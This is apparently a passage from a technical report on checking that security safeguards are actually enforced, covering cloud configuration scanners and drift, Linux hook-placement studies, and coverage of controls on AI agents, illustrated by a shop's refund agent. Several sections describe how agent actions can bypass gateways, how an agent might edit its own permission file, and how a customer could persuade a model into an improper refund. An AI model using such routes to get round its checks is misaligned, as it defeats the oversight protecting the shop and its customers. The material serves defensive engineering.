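A failed check may also be weak evidence about the live system, because providers supply defaults for whatever the files leave out. Only about a quarter of the resources that store data had encryption switched on in the Terraform files, but Google Cloud encrypts stored data by default. Since 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default. A Terraform file from the study with no public-access block might therefore fail the scan and still produce a private bucket today. The same file may also describe an older bucket that is open. The scanner can't distinguish these cases, but one query to AWS about the live bucket would show whether it is public.

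### When scanners disagree about the same file

For a scan to serve as evidence that a rule holds, two competent scanners should give the same result for that rule. Verdet and colleagues found 121 recommendations that both Checkov and Tfsec covered. The tools had 3,026 checks in common, and their results differed on 326 of them, or about 11%. The researchers investigated 97 of these differences by hand and found that Checkov was right in about four-fifths and Tfsec in most of the rest.

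In one error, Tfsec reported a failure under the bucket rule even though the project had set block_public_policy correctly, in the form that Tfsec's own documentation recommends. A more dangerous error was that Tfsec passed a file it should have failed. The file set up a connection point for web traffic with a conditional expression, which chose the encrypted protocol HTTPS for port 443 and unencrypted HTTP for any other port. Checkov correctly failed the file. Checking the plan would have been easier, since Terraform would already have worked out which protocol the expression gave. Tfsec's developers have since moved their work to a newer scanner, Trivy, so Tfsec's error rate is now mainly of historical interest, but any tool that reads expressions without evaluating them can make the same kind of error.

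Krieger and colleagues tested ten current Kubernetes scanners more systematically. They drew up 79 recommendations, 67 from published security guidelines and 12 from their own experience. For each recommendation, they introduced a single fault into a secure configuration. If a configuration could violate the recommendation in several ways, they wrote a file for each, which gave 241 files. A scanner earned credit for a recommendation if it caught at least one version of the fault and pointed to the right place in the file. The table gives the results for six of the ten scanners.

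| Scanner | Built-in rules | Recommendations detected, out of 79 |
|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 (54.4%) |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 (53.2%) |
| Polaris | 44 | 41 (51.9%) |
| Kubescape | 262 | 34 (43.0%) |
| Checkov | 113 | 30 (38.0%) |
| Kubesec | 22 | 19 (24.1%) |

The best scanner missed nearly half the recommendations, despite the generous scoring. Scanners with more rules did not reliably detect more. Polaris has about a sixth as many rules as Kubescape but detected more recommendations. Results were especially poor for permissions within the cluster, where the best tool detected 12 of 26 recommendations. Every scanner ran with its default settings, and a team that wrote its own rules could do better. The comparison also excluded paid products and tools that need a running cluster.

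The scanners also disagreed about severity. For 20 of the faults, the highest and lowest ratings were at least 5 points apart on a scale from 0 to 10. Kubesec rated a container that can write to its own system files as informational, while kube-score rated it as critical. Many teams block only findings above a chosen severity, so with the same threshold, a team using kube-score would stop the deployment and a team using Kubesec would let it through.

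Shamim and colleagues tested five scanners on real files rather than files with a single planted fault. The highest precision was 0.41 on the company's files and 0.43 on the open-source files, so more than half of even the best tool's warnings were wrong. The highest recall was 0.53 and 0.65, respectively, so every scanner missed at least a third of the violations.

A Helm chart is a package of Kubernetes templates with a list of values that the person installing it can replace, so a scan using the original values may describe an installation that never exists. In *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts*, Minna, Massacci and Tuma (2024) planned a comparison of seven chart scanners. They pointed out that different configurations can satisfy the same policy, which leaves each tool's makers to decide what to accept. *Mapping of CIS Cloud Security Policies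 and Security Best Practices* (2025), a dataset from a later study by Minna, Agathe Blaise, Tuma and Massacci, lists between 14 and 146 policies per tool. According to the abstract of *Automated Security Repair for Helm Charts*, researchers ran seven scanners on 60 of the most common charts, found several bugs and inconsistencies, and reported them to the tools' developers.

These results suggest that the shop should ask narrow questions, such as "Is public access blocked on shop-invoices?" The provider can give a definite answer to that, whereas the answer to "Did the scanner pass?" depends heavily on which scanner the shop bought.

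### Mismatches from the first day

An application's running configuration can differ from its declared configuration as soon as it starts, because the configuration files describe only part of what the program does. Bufalino and colleagues installed 287 open-source applications from six organisations in a Kubernetes cluster. They compared the network ports (numbered entry points for connections) listed in the configuration files with the ports that were open.

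Apache Flink, a program for processing data streams, illustrates the method. Its configuration file declared ports 6121, 6123 and 8081. When the researchers listed the open ports in the running container, they found 6123 and 8081 but not 6121, and they also found 43271, which the file did not declare. Someone relying on the file would therefore have been wrong about two of the four ports. Such mismatches can occur because Kubernetes does not open or close ports based on these declarations, which are only informational.

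An undeclared port can be a serious security risk. Concourse, a program that builds and tests software, has a central server that opens ports for sending commands to the workers it controls. Only the server itself should be able to reach these ports, but any other application in the cluster could connect to them. The researchers used them to start containers of their choice and alter running jobs. No scan of the configuration files could have found these ports, because the program picks their numbers when it runs.

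The study identified 634 network misconfigurations in the 287 applications, most of which existing tools could not detect. Some are simple omissions, such as the lack of any network policy, so not all 634 are differences between the configuration files and the running system. Developers have fixed problems in more than thirty applications after hearing from the researchers. The result is good evidence for inspecting running systems, because the applications were freshly installed and no administrator had been able to change them yet. *KubeFence* (2025) makes the related criticism that static Kubernetes tools run before deployment and leave the system exposed to malicious requests afterwards.

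### How drift arises and how engineers find it

Drift in the usual sense begins when someone changes the live system without changing the code. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about why engineers do this. During an outage, engineers use whatever tool is quickest. When tuning performance, they would rather press a button than write and deploy code for each trial. When tracking down a fault, they switch on extra logging for an hour. These changes are all legitimate, but they cause drift if nobody copies them back into the code.

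Suppose a partner company can't fetch its invoices, and one of the shop's engineers fixes the problem by making the bucket public on the AWS website. The Terraform files still contain the block on public access, so the next scan passes. The next time someone runs Terraform's plan command, it compares the files with the live bucket and proposes to restore the block. The invoices stay exposed until someone applies that change, which takes less than a day if the team deploys daily, but three weeks if nobody touches this part of the infrastructure for that long.

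When Terraform restores the block, the partner loses access again, possibly without warning. Yang and colleagues mention downtime and financial penalties among the consequences of such reversals. Automatic correction therefore helps maintain a safeguard but sometimes causes harm elsewhere. Kubernetes goes further by continuously adjusting the running system to match its declared state, though only for settings that the declaration covers.

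Terraform also checks for changes only to the resources it manages, which it records in a state file. If the engineer had copied the invoices to a new public bucket, the plan would not have shown the new bucket. To find such resources, some commercial tools repeatedly list everything in the account. This takes many requests across all of the provider's regions and services, may exceed the provider's limits, and still leaves a delay before a new resource is found.

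NSync, Yang and colleagues' system, uses the provider's log instead. Services such as AWS CloudTrail record changes whichever tool made them, so the log contains an entry for the new bucket. A language model uses the log and the Terraform files to infer what the engineer intended, then writes a change to the files. The researchers tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five real Terraform projects. In 97% of scenarios, at least one of three attempts was correct, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. On a single attempt, NSync averaged 80% and the ordinary agent 49%.

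Updating the code to match the running configuration keeps the code current, but it doesn't fix a broken safeguard. After Tuesday night's events, a perfect run of NSync would write the public bucket into the code. The declared and running configurations would then agree, but both would break the rule. Their agreement is evidence that a safeguard is in force only if the code still contains that safeguard. The shop would therefore need to scan NSync's proposed change like any other and have a person decide which version is right.

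Finding drift is also less useful if important changes get lost among trivial ones. In *Demo* (2026), Bhagvanthakur presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts the differences Terraform reports into four levels by the kind of resource and setting. It rates changes to access rules and encryption keys as critical, for example, and changes to labels as low. Bhagvanthakur tested it in a purpose-built AWS environment with more than 150 Terraform workspaces and 847 resources. Of the 62 changes introduced, 8 affected security and 34 were routine adjustments to the number of servers.

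Plain Terraform reported all 62 changes. Showing only the two highest severity levels cut this by 73%, to 17, and ignoring a list of expected changes cut it to 12. Seven of the eight security changes remained. The paper gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and even that is a rough estimate with so few cases. The missed change was to the software version that a small cloud program runs on, which the rules had rated as medium. The tool rates a change by the setting it affects and ignores the new value, so opening a storage bucket and closing one would get the same rating.

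For anyone who relies on drift checks, the scan failure rate may matter more than the more prominent results. At first, 80% of the workspaces could not be scanned because the tool lacked the files that supply values for variables. After Bhagvanthakur changed the tool to find these files, 85% of scans succeeded. A dashboard that showed no drift for the remaining 15% would be misleading because those scans failed, so it should distinguish "no difference found" from "not examined".

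*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a monitoring tool gives a wrong reading. A tool for fetching logs may return an empty answer because of a fault, and an agent may then conclude that all is well. The paper's system, also called RIVA, must check a property in two different ways before it reaches a verdict. For instance, it might both ping a server and send it a message to establish whether it is reachable. One language-model agent proposes and runs the checks, and another interprets the results.

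In the tests, a standard agent completed 27.3% of tasks when one tool returned empty answers, and RIVA completed 50.0%. When every tool worked, the standard agent completed 28.0% and RIVA 43.8%. A broken tool is very unlikely to have helped RIVA, so its higher score in that condition probably reflects chance or the mix of tasks. The tasks came from a general benchmark of faults in cloud applications, and none of the figures measures drift detection specifically. An accuracy of about half is far too low for deciding whether a safeguard is on. Taking a second, independent reading is a sound principle, and an ordinary script can apply it to a single setting without a language model.

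It is uncertain how common drift is. Bhagvanthakur cites a figure that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week, but it comes from a 2024 survey by Firefly, which sells software for managing drift, and "measurable drift" could include a changed label. Neither the interviews by Yang and colleagues nor the scenarios that researchers created for their tests provide an independent rate. Drift is probably a normal part of running cloud systems, since engineers have many ordinary reasons to cause it, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how often it disables a safeguard.

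### What carries over to agents

An agent has at least as many parts that can change outside the reviewed code. The shop's staff might edit the prompt in a web console to make the agent friendlier. A developer's own settings file might loosen the harness's permission rules. Some model providers offer a general model name that refers to the newest version, so the model can change without anyone at the shop doing anything. Direct evidence is lacking on how often such changes weaken safeguards. The policy-as-code study helps little because only six of its 399 repositories were for running machine-learning systems and one was an AI research project.

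For safeguards outside the model, the lessons from the cloud apply almost unchanged. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) note in *guardscope* that agent gateways use the same policy languages as cloud tools, including OPA's Rego and Cedar, and that an action their method counts as checked may still get through because of a badly configured policy. The shop should therefore check the same things for its refund gateway as it would for an admission controller: whether the rule is loaded and set to deny, who is exempt, and what happens to a 2,000-dollar refund if the gateway's policy engine is down. For payments, refusing is clearly better when the engine is down, because a delayed refund does much less damage than letting refunds through unchecked.

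The shop can read most of these settings back from the running system and compare them with the approved version. For files on its own machines, it can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents do. It can check the prompt and the model version in much the same way, but the result is weaker evidence.

| Part of the agent | How to compare it with the approved version | What a match leaves uncertain |
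|---|---|---|
| Refund rule and its mode | Read both back from the gateway | Whether every payment goes through the gateway |
| Harness and permission settings | Compare hashes of the installed files, then list the settings in force | Whether another route avoids the harness's checks |
| Prompt | Compare the approved text with the text the harness sends | Whether the model will follow it |
| Model version | Compare the approved version with the one in the provider's replies | What the model will do with a new message |

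The bottom two rows differ from the bucket case. AWS applies a bucket's settings the same way to every request, so someone who reads them correctly knows whether a stranger can access the bucket. Reading the prompt "never refund more than 200 dollars without approval" does not give the same certainty about how the model will respond. Even when the prompt and model are exactly those approved, a persuasive customer may still get the model to request a 900-dollar refund.

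Comparison is still worthwhile for prompts and models, even though a match is uninformative. If it shows that the shop tested its agent with one prompt and now runs another, the test results may no longer apply. OpenAI's experiments with different harnesses and system prompts suggest how much results can differ. The shop could record the prompt's hash, the model version and the gateway's mode with each refund. If a payment looked suspicious, investigators would then know which configuration had produced it and could find every other payment made under the same one.

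Who can change the settings also matters. A cloud engineer needs an account and a reason to make the invoice bucket public, but an agent that can run commands on the machine where its permission file is stored may be able to edit the file during a task, between two scheduled comparisons. The shop should keep the refund limit and its mode where the agent has no permission to write, and have the provider log any change to them. A cloud-style audit would then be checking for mistakes by a small number of people, which is what engineers designed it to do. The shop can also check that the settings work by sending a test refund of 201 dollars without approval, which the gateway must refuse.

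## Whether the check stands in front of every action

If the shop's gateway refuses the test refund of 201 dollars, its rule is loaded and set to block. The agent might still have another way to pay, which the test can't detect. To rule that out, the shop has to establish the third condition for enforcement, complete mediation, which requires every sensitive action to pass an enforcement point first.

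This condition is harder to confirm than the first two because it covers every route to the payment provider, including any that nobody has thought of. A route that lacks the check is also easy to overlook because legitimate refunds still go through as usual, whereas customers complain within a day if a rule is too strict.

### The reference monitor

Complete mediation comes from the idea of a reference monitor, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user who could write programs might trick the operating system into fetching secret data. Most computers of the time checked which parts of memory a user's program could read but suspended the check for the operating system. A flaw anywhere in the operating system's 100,000 or more instructions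 could expose everything.

When a program tries to use data, a device or another program, a reference monitor checks whether the user is allowed to do so. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every request, including those from the operating system itself, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder worded the second requirement as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", which still appears on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*.

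The requirements depend on one another, because proving a small check correct is of little use if the agent can edit or bypass it.

### Hooks in the Linux kernel

In 2002 a team at IBM tested complete mediation in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, first by running the kernel and then by reading its code. The kernel included an addition called Linux Security Modules (LSM), which puts hooks into the kernel's code. A hook is a point where the kernel calls a separate security module, which allows or denies an operation before the kernel carries it out. Administrators can choose the module, and so the policy, without changing the rest of the kernel.

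The developers could have put all the checks at the system-call boundary, where programs make requests to the kernel. Every request passes that point, so it would have been easy to show that nothing avoided the checks. But the kernel might then use a different object from the one the module had checked. For example, if a program asks to open a file by name and someone swaps the file after the check, the kernel opens a file that the module hasn't checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw.

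A hook beside the operation largely avoids the problem, because it checks the object the kernel is about to use. But the kernel then has no single point that everything passes through. Almost any function might read or change sensitive data, and the LSM developers placed the hooks by hand. The shop faces a similar choice between one gateway in front of its tools and a check inside each function that pays out money.

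To make the question manageable, the IBM team looked at "controlled operations", which read or change a field in one of the kernel's main data structures, such as those for files, running programs and network connections. Mediation is complete if a hook has checked the object before any controlled operation on it. The team assumed, but did not try to prove, that all other sensitive data can be reached only through these structures.

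### Labels for checked and unchecked objects

For the static study, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned the question into one about types. Programming languages use types to stop a programmer from, say, passing a name to a function that needs a number. CQUAL, an analysis tool for the C language, lets its users add labels to types. The team used two, "checked" and "unchecked", with the relation:

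checked < unchecked

A checked object can go anywhere an unchecked one can, but not the other way round. Every object starts as unchecked, and only a hook can make it checked. A function that performs a controlled operation accepts only checked objects. CQUAL reports a type error if any path through the program lets an object reach a controlled operation without passing through a hook. The method resembles taint analysis, with the hook as the sanitising check.

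In the shop's code, the labels would work like this:

```
def pay_refund(refund: Checked): ...

def handle_refund(refund: Unchecked):
    approved = check_refund(refund)   # gives a Checked refund or stops
    pay_refund(approved)              # accepted

def holiday_return(refund: Unchecked):
    pay_refund(refund)                # type error
```

The kernel had too many objects to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to insert the labels. CQUAL gave each variable one label for its lifetime, so after each hook a script created a second variable labelled "checked" and used it in place of the original on the lines below. This is valid only if the program can't reach those lines without running the hook. The modified compiler tested for that too, and the researchers dealt with the few exceptions themselves.

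Zhang and colleagues analysed four parts of Linux 2.4.9 and got 524 type errors, counting each path to an unchecked use separately. Most were false alarms. Many paths ended in functions that only set up a new object or counted how many parts of the kernel were using one. These functions change a controlled field but don't need permission to do it. The researchers reviewed the functions where the errors ended, judged 19 harmless, and reran the analysis without them.

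| Part of the kernel | Type errors at first | After excluding harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between programs | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

A short list of exclusions removed about 75% of the errors, nearly all of them in the networking code. The researchers expected to reuse the list, since these functions seldom change between versions. Someone still has to confirm after each release that the functions haven't changed, because a function wrongly on the list would hide every unchecked path that ends in it.

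The analysis also led the researchers to an exploitable flaw in the file-locking code. A program refers to its open files by number. When a program requested a lock, the kernel looked up the file with that number and had the security module check whether the program was allowed to lock it. The kernel then passed the number, rather than the checked file, to the function that set the lock, which looked up the number again. A program doing two things at once could make the number refer to a different file between the two lookups. It could then lock a file without the required permission, including one that the login program needed to lock.

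CQUAL reported the problem because the second lookup produced a new, unchecked object. Ordinary test runs would rarely have revealed it, because in a well-behaved program the number refers to the same file both times. The log would contain a permission check followed by a lock on the file that had passed it. The shop would have the same flaw if its check approved "the third refund in the queue" and pay_refund then looked up the third refund again.

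Linux without LSM did not have this flaw, because it ran its own validation after the second lookup. The developers had put the new hook in the wrong place, and they accepted a fix.

Some of the other errors were hard to classify. In several places a hook checked one data structure and the kernel then changed a different one linked to it. Users couldn't easily alter the link, so the researchers couldn't say whether an attack was possible. They were surprised to find so few exploitable errors in such a broad analysis.

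The study also left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the controlled objects. When the kernel copied a field from a data structure into a variable that was already "checked", CQUAL treated the new value as checked too. The researchers knew how to correct this but had not yet done so. An inspection can in principle cover every path, but shortcuts in the tool can make it miss some, so a report with no errors would not have proved complete mediation.

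The analysis was easy to repeat. CQUAL took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, after half an hour of compiling. The team later ran it on Linux 2.4.18 with little manual work beyond sorting out the false alarms.

### Looking for inconsistent checks

*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes a way to log the kernel's operations as it runs. A modified compiler inserted a call before every controlled operation to record the object, the field and whether the kernel was reading or writing. A security module recorded each permission check. Other markers showed when each system call began and ended, so the researchers could match checks to operations.

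The log records which checks ran, but not which ones should have run. Nobody had a full list of the required checks, and compiling one would have taken a lot of work. Edwards and colleagues instead assumed that the developers had placed most of the hooks correctly, so if an operation's checks differed from those of similar operations, the difference was probably a mistake.

Some differences are always suspicious. Let x and y be two operations during the same system call, and let A(x) be the set of checks the kernel had made for x. Then:

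x and y do the same thing ⟹ A(x) = A(y)

The checks on an operation should not depend on the path the kernel took to reach it. They can legitimately depend on other factors, since opening a file for writing needs a different permission from opening it for reading. The analysis software therefore sorted operations into the largest groups with identical checks. It tried grouping by system call first, then by the call's inputs, then by the kind of object, and then by finer distinctions. A person reviewed the resulting groups.

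One example concerns a field that determines which program receives signals about activity on a file. The log contained two kinds of request that changed it:

| Request | Effect on the field | Checks in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Set the owner | Stores the chosen program | General file-control check and set-owner check |
| Give up a lease on the file | Resets it to zero | General file-control check only |

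Both requests changed the same field, but only the first triggered the check that protected it. The researchers read the code and confirmed that a program could clear the owner without permission. A related request could change which signal the kernel sent, also without the set-owner check. The third bug was in an old version of the call that sets a program's group memberships, which lacked the hook present in the current version. The developers fixed all three.

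Some inconsistencies were not bugs. For example, when a program read a file, the kernel also accessed the file's folder without a separate check. It did this only to determine whether to notify another program that was watching the folder, and only after permitting the read.

Both studies also found an anomaly in how LSM checked file reads. LSM rechecked a program's permission on each ordinary read, in case the permission had changed since the program opened the file. But a program that had mapped the file into its memory could keep reading without further checks. After a discussion, the developers left the code as it was and documented that the repeated check suits only files that programs do not map. Neither method could have settled this, because it depends on what the rule is supposed to be.

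Logging one system call in 20 made a standard benchmark about 10% slower, taking it from 3 minutes 4 seconds to 3 minutes 24 seconds. The team logged only a sample because a full log would have grown faster than the disk could store it. Sampling did little harm here because the benchmark repeated the same calls. It would be a poor choice for the shop, since a log of one tool call in 20 would have only a 5% chance of containing any particular improper refund. An agent also makes few enough tool calls to log them all.

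The more serious limitation is that the log covers only code that runs. The benchmark ran about 20% of the kernel's code. The researchers added a vulnerability scanner, a compilation of the kernel, some everyday use and test programs they wrote when something looked suspicious. A monitor attached to an ordinary workload would probably never have recorded the bug in the old group-membership call. The standard C library of the time no longer used that call, so the team had to write a program in assembly language to demonstrate the problem.

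The search for inconsistencies cannot detect a check that is missing everywhere, because the log is then consistent. If a shop had never required approval for store credit, for example, none of its store-credit payments would stand out. The team therefore used the groups as a starting point and had a person judge whether each group had the right checks.

### Using runtime results in the static analysis

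Because the static study used only two labels, it could establish that some hook came before an operation, but not that all the right hooks did. For example, a program needs permission to enter a folder, write to it and remove files from it before it can remove a file from that folder. An object that had passed only the first of these checks would still count as "checked".

Zhang and colleagues showed how to solve this by giving each check its own label. If an operation needs checks C₁ and C₂, the labels are:

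checked for both < checked for C₁ < unchecked

checked for both < checked for C₂ < unchecked

The operation accepts only objects with the label "checked for both". CQUAL then reports any path that is missing at least one of the checks. The shop could label refunds the same way if large ones needed both a manager's approval and a fraud check.

Working out from the code which checks each operation needed would have taken a much more complex analysis, so the team took the requirements from the runtime logs instead. For the folder, the logs showed three checks before each removal. The static analysis could then look for those three on every path, including paths that no test had taken. The errors that the static analysis reported also gave the team ideas for new test programs.

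In *Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework*, Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang (2004) later pointed out this gap in the earlier static work. They added a static version of the search for inconsistencies, which reduces the dependence on test runs.

Requirements taken from a log can be wrong in the same ways as the log. The static analysis would not look for a necessary check that the kernel never made during the tests, and it would have no requirement for an operation that the tests never reached. A person who knows the policy still has to read the list of requirements, though it is far shorter than the kernel's code.

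The two studies' bug counts can't show which method is better, because the researchers examined different kernel versions and the runtime analysis concentrated on the file system while the static one covered four areas. The kind of bug is more informative. The locking flaw involved a rare sequence of events that was plain from the code. The owner-field bug was a difference between the checks that two requests triggered, and a two-label analysis would have accepted both requests because each had passed a hook. Edwards and colleagues concluded that the methods are complementary, and their results support that.

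### Measuring coverage in agents

The kernel is one large program with its source in one place. But an agent's actions may pass through a harness, a gateway, several tool servers and the operating system, each of which may come from a different company. An analysis of one program's types can't follow an action through all of these. The shop needs to know which actions reach its control, and that depends on how the parts are connected.

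Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure this. They listed 15 types of action path, the routes by which a model's decision can take effect. They described eight designs, ranging from no control, through gateways and checks in the harness, to enforcement in the operating system's kernel. For each combination of path and design, they worked out whether the control would check the action.

The software has a static stage and an empirical one. In the static stage, it analyses the control's source code and predicts which of the 15 types the control can check, listing the files that support each verdict. A verdict can also be "conditional" or "uncertain". In the empirical stage, it installs the control with a real harness and runs 15 actions. No language model takes part, so the actions are the same in every run.

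Before measuring anything, guardscope sends one action that the policy must refuse, much like the shop's test refund. The run continues only if the control blocks the action and records the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would appear to miss actions it normally checks.

A separate sensor records what happens in the operating system's kernel throughout the run, and the researchers treat this record as the ground truth. The control's own log counts only as a claim. By comparing the two, guardscope puts each action into one of three main classes:

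- **Checked:** the action reached the control, which allowed or refused it.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without reaching the control.
- **Prevented:** something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped the action.

If the control logs a refusal, guardscope also checks that the kernel's record has no sign of the action. If the action went ahead despite the refusal, the two records would not match.

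The main result is that a control's coverage depends on where its enforcement point is. However good its rules are, a control checks only the actions that cross that point. The table gives the number of action types that four of the designs should check, according to the researchers' analysis, excluding those where the answer depends on the installation.

| Position of the control | Types checked, out of 15 | What the control can read about an action |
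|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Full content of the request |
| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 | Full content of the request |
| Harness's own permission check | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and history of the process |

Controls that cover more actions have less information about what each action means. The gateway can read the amount in a refund request, but in the kernel the same refund is only a network connection from a certain process. A control in the kernel also has to separate the agent's activity from that of unrelated programs. It is therefore better to check the refund limit at the gateway and use the kernel to make sure that nothing bypasses the gateway.

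Some systems try to add the meaning that system calls lack. Tether, the verified gate for shell commands, translates system calls into actions such as reading and copying. *AgentBouncer* (2026) stops each system call before the kernel carries it out. If no ready-made profile covers the call, a language model uses the user's task and the current tool call to judge whether the system call is necessary and safe. This gives the low-level check more context but makes the decision depend on a model's judgement.

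Adding controls does not always widen coverage. When Toyoda and colleagues put a gateway in front of a harness that already had its own permission check, the combination had more information about the tool calls but checked no additional types of action. A buyer who judged safety by the number of products would have overestimated the safety of the combination. The researchers also sorted several dozen existing systems into their eight designs and found that most were in positions with narrower coverage.

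In the test runs, the measured outcomes matched the analysis for the types of action tested. The basic gateway design gave the same counts with two independently written harnesses, which suggests that the control's position matters more than the harness. Eight of the 15 actions bypassed ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the tests. A control in the kernel could cover more actions, but it checks only the events to which its developers have attached it. A prediction based on position alone would have overestimated ActPlane's coverage, which is a good reason to measure coverage as well as predict it.

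The workload had 15 actions, but they covered only four of the 15 types. The table's figures for the other 11 types, including all the conditional cases, are well-argued predictions rather than measurements. They come from analysis that the researchers developed in discussion with language models.

The kernel's record is also a limited ground truth because it omits the content of messages and does not identify the tool behind an operation. Guardscope therefore has to match events to actions by their targets and processes. This works in a test where the researchers know all the targets in advance, but it would be harder on a busy machine.

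An action can also count as checked in guardscope when the gate decided it wrongly, for example by applying the wrong limit to a refund. The verified gate in *Agenra* (2026) has a similar limitation. It confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but cannot determine whether the reviewer was right to give it. The researchers did not test guardscope's controls against attackers, and a single refusal in the kernel-level run is too little evidence to show that the control enforces its policy well.

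Coverage also matters inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring of the company's internal traffic, meant to detect misaligned models and unauthorized agent behaviour early enough for people to intervene.

### Closing the other routes

So far the methods look for actions that avoid a check. An engineer can also arrange the system so that such actions fail. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) does this for SoundGate, a gate that holds back an agent's actions until it releases them. The paper's theorem has the form:

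every outside action waits for release ⟹ every run obeys the gate's four rules

The part before the arrow is an assumption, as it is for the other verified gates, and the paper handles it by configuring the machine. The operating system's kernel lets the agent's tools connect only to the gate, so a tool that tries to contact the payment provider directly gets an error. With this rule, the engineer doesn't have to foresee which command the model will write.

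This arrangement covers effects that travel over the network. These effects include all the violations the study measured, as well as the shop's refunds. An agent that could damage files on its own machine would need further restrictions.

The shop can apply the same idea with modest effort. It can keep the payment provider's key in the gate alone, on a machine where the agent can't run commands, and let the agent's machine connect only to the gate and the few other services it needs. The inspector then has a much smaller task, which is to read the gate's code, the list of permitted connections and the list of places where the key is stored, instead of tracing every path through the harness and its tools. The two lists are settings, so the inspector should read them from the running system.

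The shop can test the arrangement by copying guardscope's comparison, with the payment provider's records as the ground truth. Each refund above 200 dollars should match one decision by the gate.

| Gate's record | Provider's record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Payment | The gate checked the refund and let it through |
| Refused | No payment | The refusal worked |
| Refused | Payment | The refusal failed, or the money went by another route |
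| No decision | Payment | The refund bypassed the gate |

The comparison needs an order number and an amount in both records, and the agent must not be able to write to either record. It should also include payments that the provider doesn't label as refunds, since a bypass may not use the usual form. A payment in the last row is evidence of a bypass even if no one yet knows how the agent made it.

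## Safeguards whose decision depends on a model

Even if every payment passes through the shop's gate, the gate may decide wrongly, which would breach the fourth condition for enforcement. Critics of inspection argue that no code scan can show how an agent will behave, because its behaviour comes from a model. They are right about the agent's requests, but whether the argument also applies to a safeguard depends on what makes the safeguard's decision.

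### Conditions, judges and instructions

The shop could decide refunds with a fixed condition in its code, such as the comparison with 200. The code could instead send the conversation to a second model, called a judge, and pay only if the judge classifies the claim as genuine. Or the shop could rely on the agent's own model, by writing an instruction in the prompt or choosing a model that its developer has trained to be careful with money.

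| What decides | Example | What a scan can establish | What a scan leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed condition | A refund above 200 dollars needs a person's approval | No model output can cause a larger payment without approval | Whether the condition serves the shop's purpose |
| Model judge | A second model must classify the claim as genuine | The code asks the judge before every payment and acts on the answer | What the judge will answer |
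| Instruction or training | The prompt tells the agent to refuse suspicious claims | The wording of the prompt, and that the harness sends it | Whether the model will comply |

The conclusion about the fixed condition holds because the inspector assumes the model could output anything. The same method gives a weaker result for a model acting as a judge, because a judge that could answer anything could call every false claim genuine. If the safeguard is a trained disposition, the shop's code doesn't even contain wording for the inspector to read.

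### Small refunds that add up

A fixed condition can work as written without achieving its purpose. Suppose a customer requests a 150-dollar refund on order 1050 and repeats the request on each of the next three days. Each payment passes both the check in handle_refund and the refund monitor, so the agent pays 600 dollars in total without anyone's approval.

The shop can close this gap with a rule about the running total. For refund i in the trace, let oᵢ be the order and aᵢ the amount. The total refunded on that order, including this payment, is:

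Sᵢ = sum of aⱼ over all refunds j ≤ i with oⱼ = oᵢ

The rule for every refund i is then:

Sᵢ > 200 ⟹ before event i, a person approved a total of at least Sᵢ on order oᵢ

| Request on order 1050 | Total if paid | Limit per payment | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 150 dollars | 150 | Allow | Allow |
| Refund 150 dollars again | 300 | Allow | Refuse |
| The same refund, after a person approves a total of 300 | 300 | Allow | Allow |

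The gate should look up earlier refunds in the payment provider's records, not in a single session. It also has to process refunds on the same order one at a time. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the gate could find a total of zero earlier refunds for each and approve both.

A customer with four orders could still collect 150 dollars on each. The shop could add a limit per customer, but the customer could then open more accounts. Each new rule covers another quantity the shop can measure, but the shop's aim is to pay people who are owed money, and no total shows whether someone is owed money.

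Sincerity is the clearest example. Suppose two customers write that their mugs arrived cracked and attach similar photographs, but one of them dropped the mug. If the two cases don't differ in anything the shop can record, a rule over the trace must give both customers the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. A model judge has the same problem because it reads the same record. It can help only when the record contains a clue that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as a photograph of a different mug.

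### What model judges miss

Much of a customer-service policy depends on facts outside the tool call. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classified the policy requirements in τ²-bench, a successor to the airline and retail benchmark τ-bench. A check limited to a call's arguments could decide 14 of the 43 airline requirements and none of the 28 retail ones. Half of the retail requirements needed only facts from the database, such as an order's status, which ordinary code can look up. The other half depended at least partly on the conversation, such as whether the customer had explicitly agreed to a change.

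The shop can turn some of these into fixed conditions by giving the customer a button to press instead of having software interpret a message. For the rest, companies often use a model as the judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well this works on 2,160 τ²-bench conversations. They came from 90 tasks, which two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted three times under four sets of safeguards. Im scored every conversation in several ways:

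- **Native scoring** compared the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- **A model judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript, and in a second version also read the company's policy.
- **A commit check** compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one.

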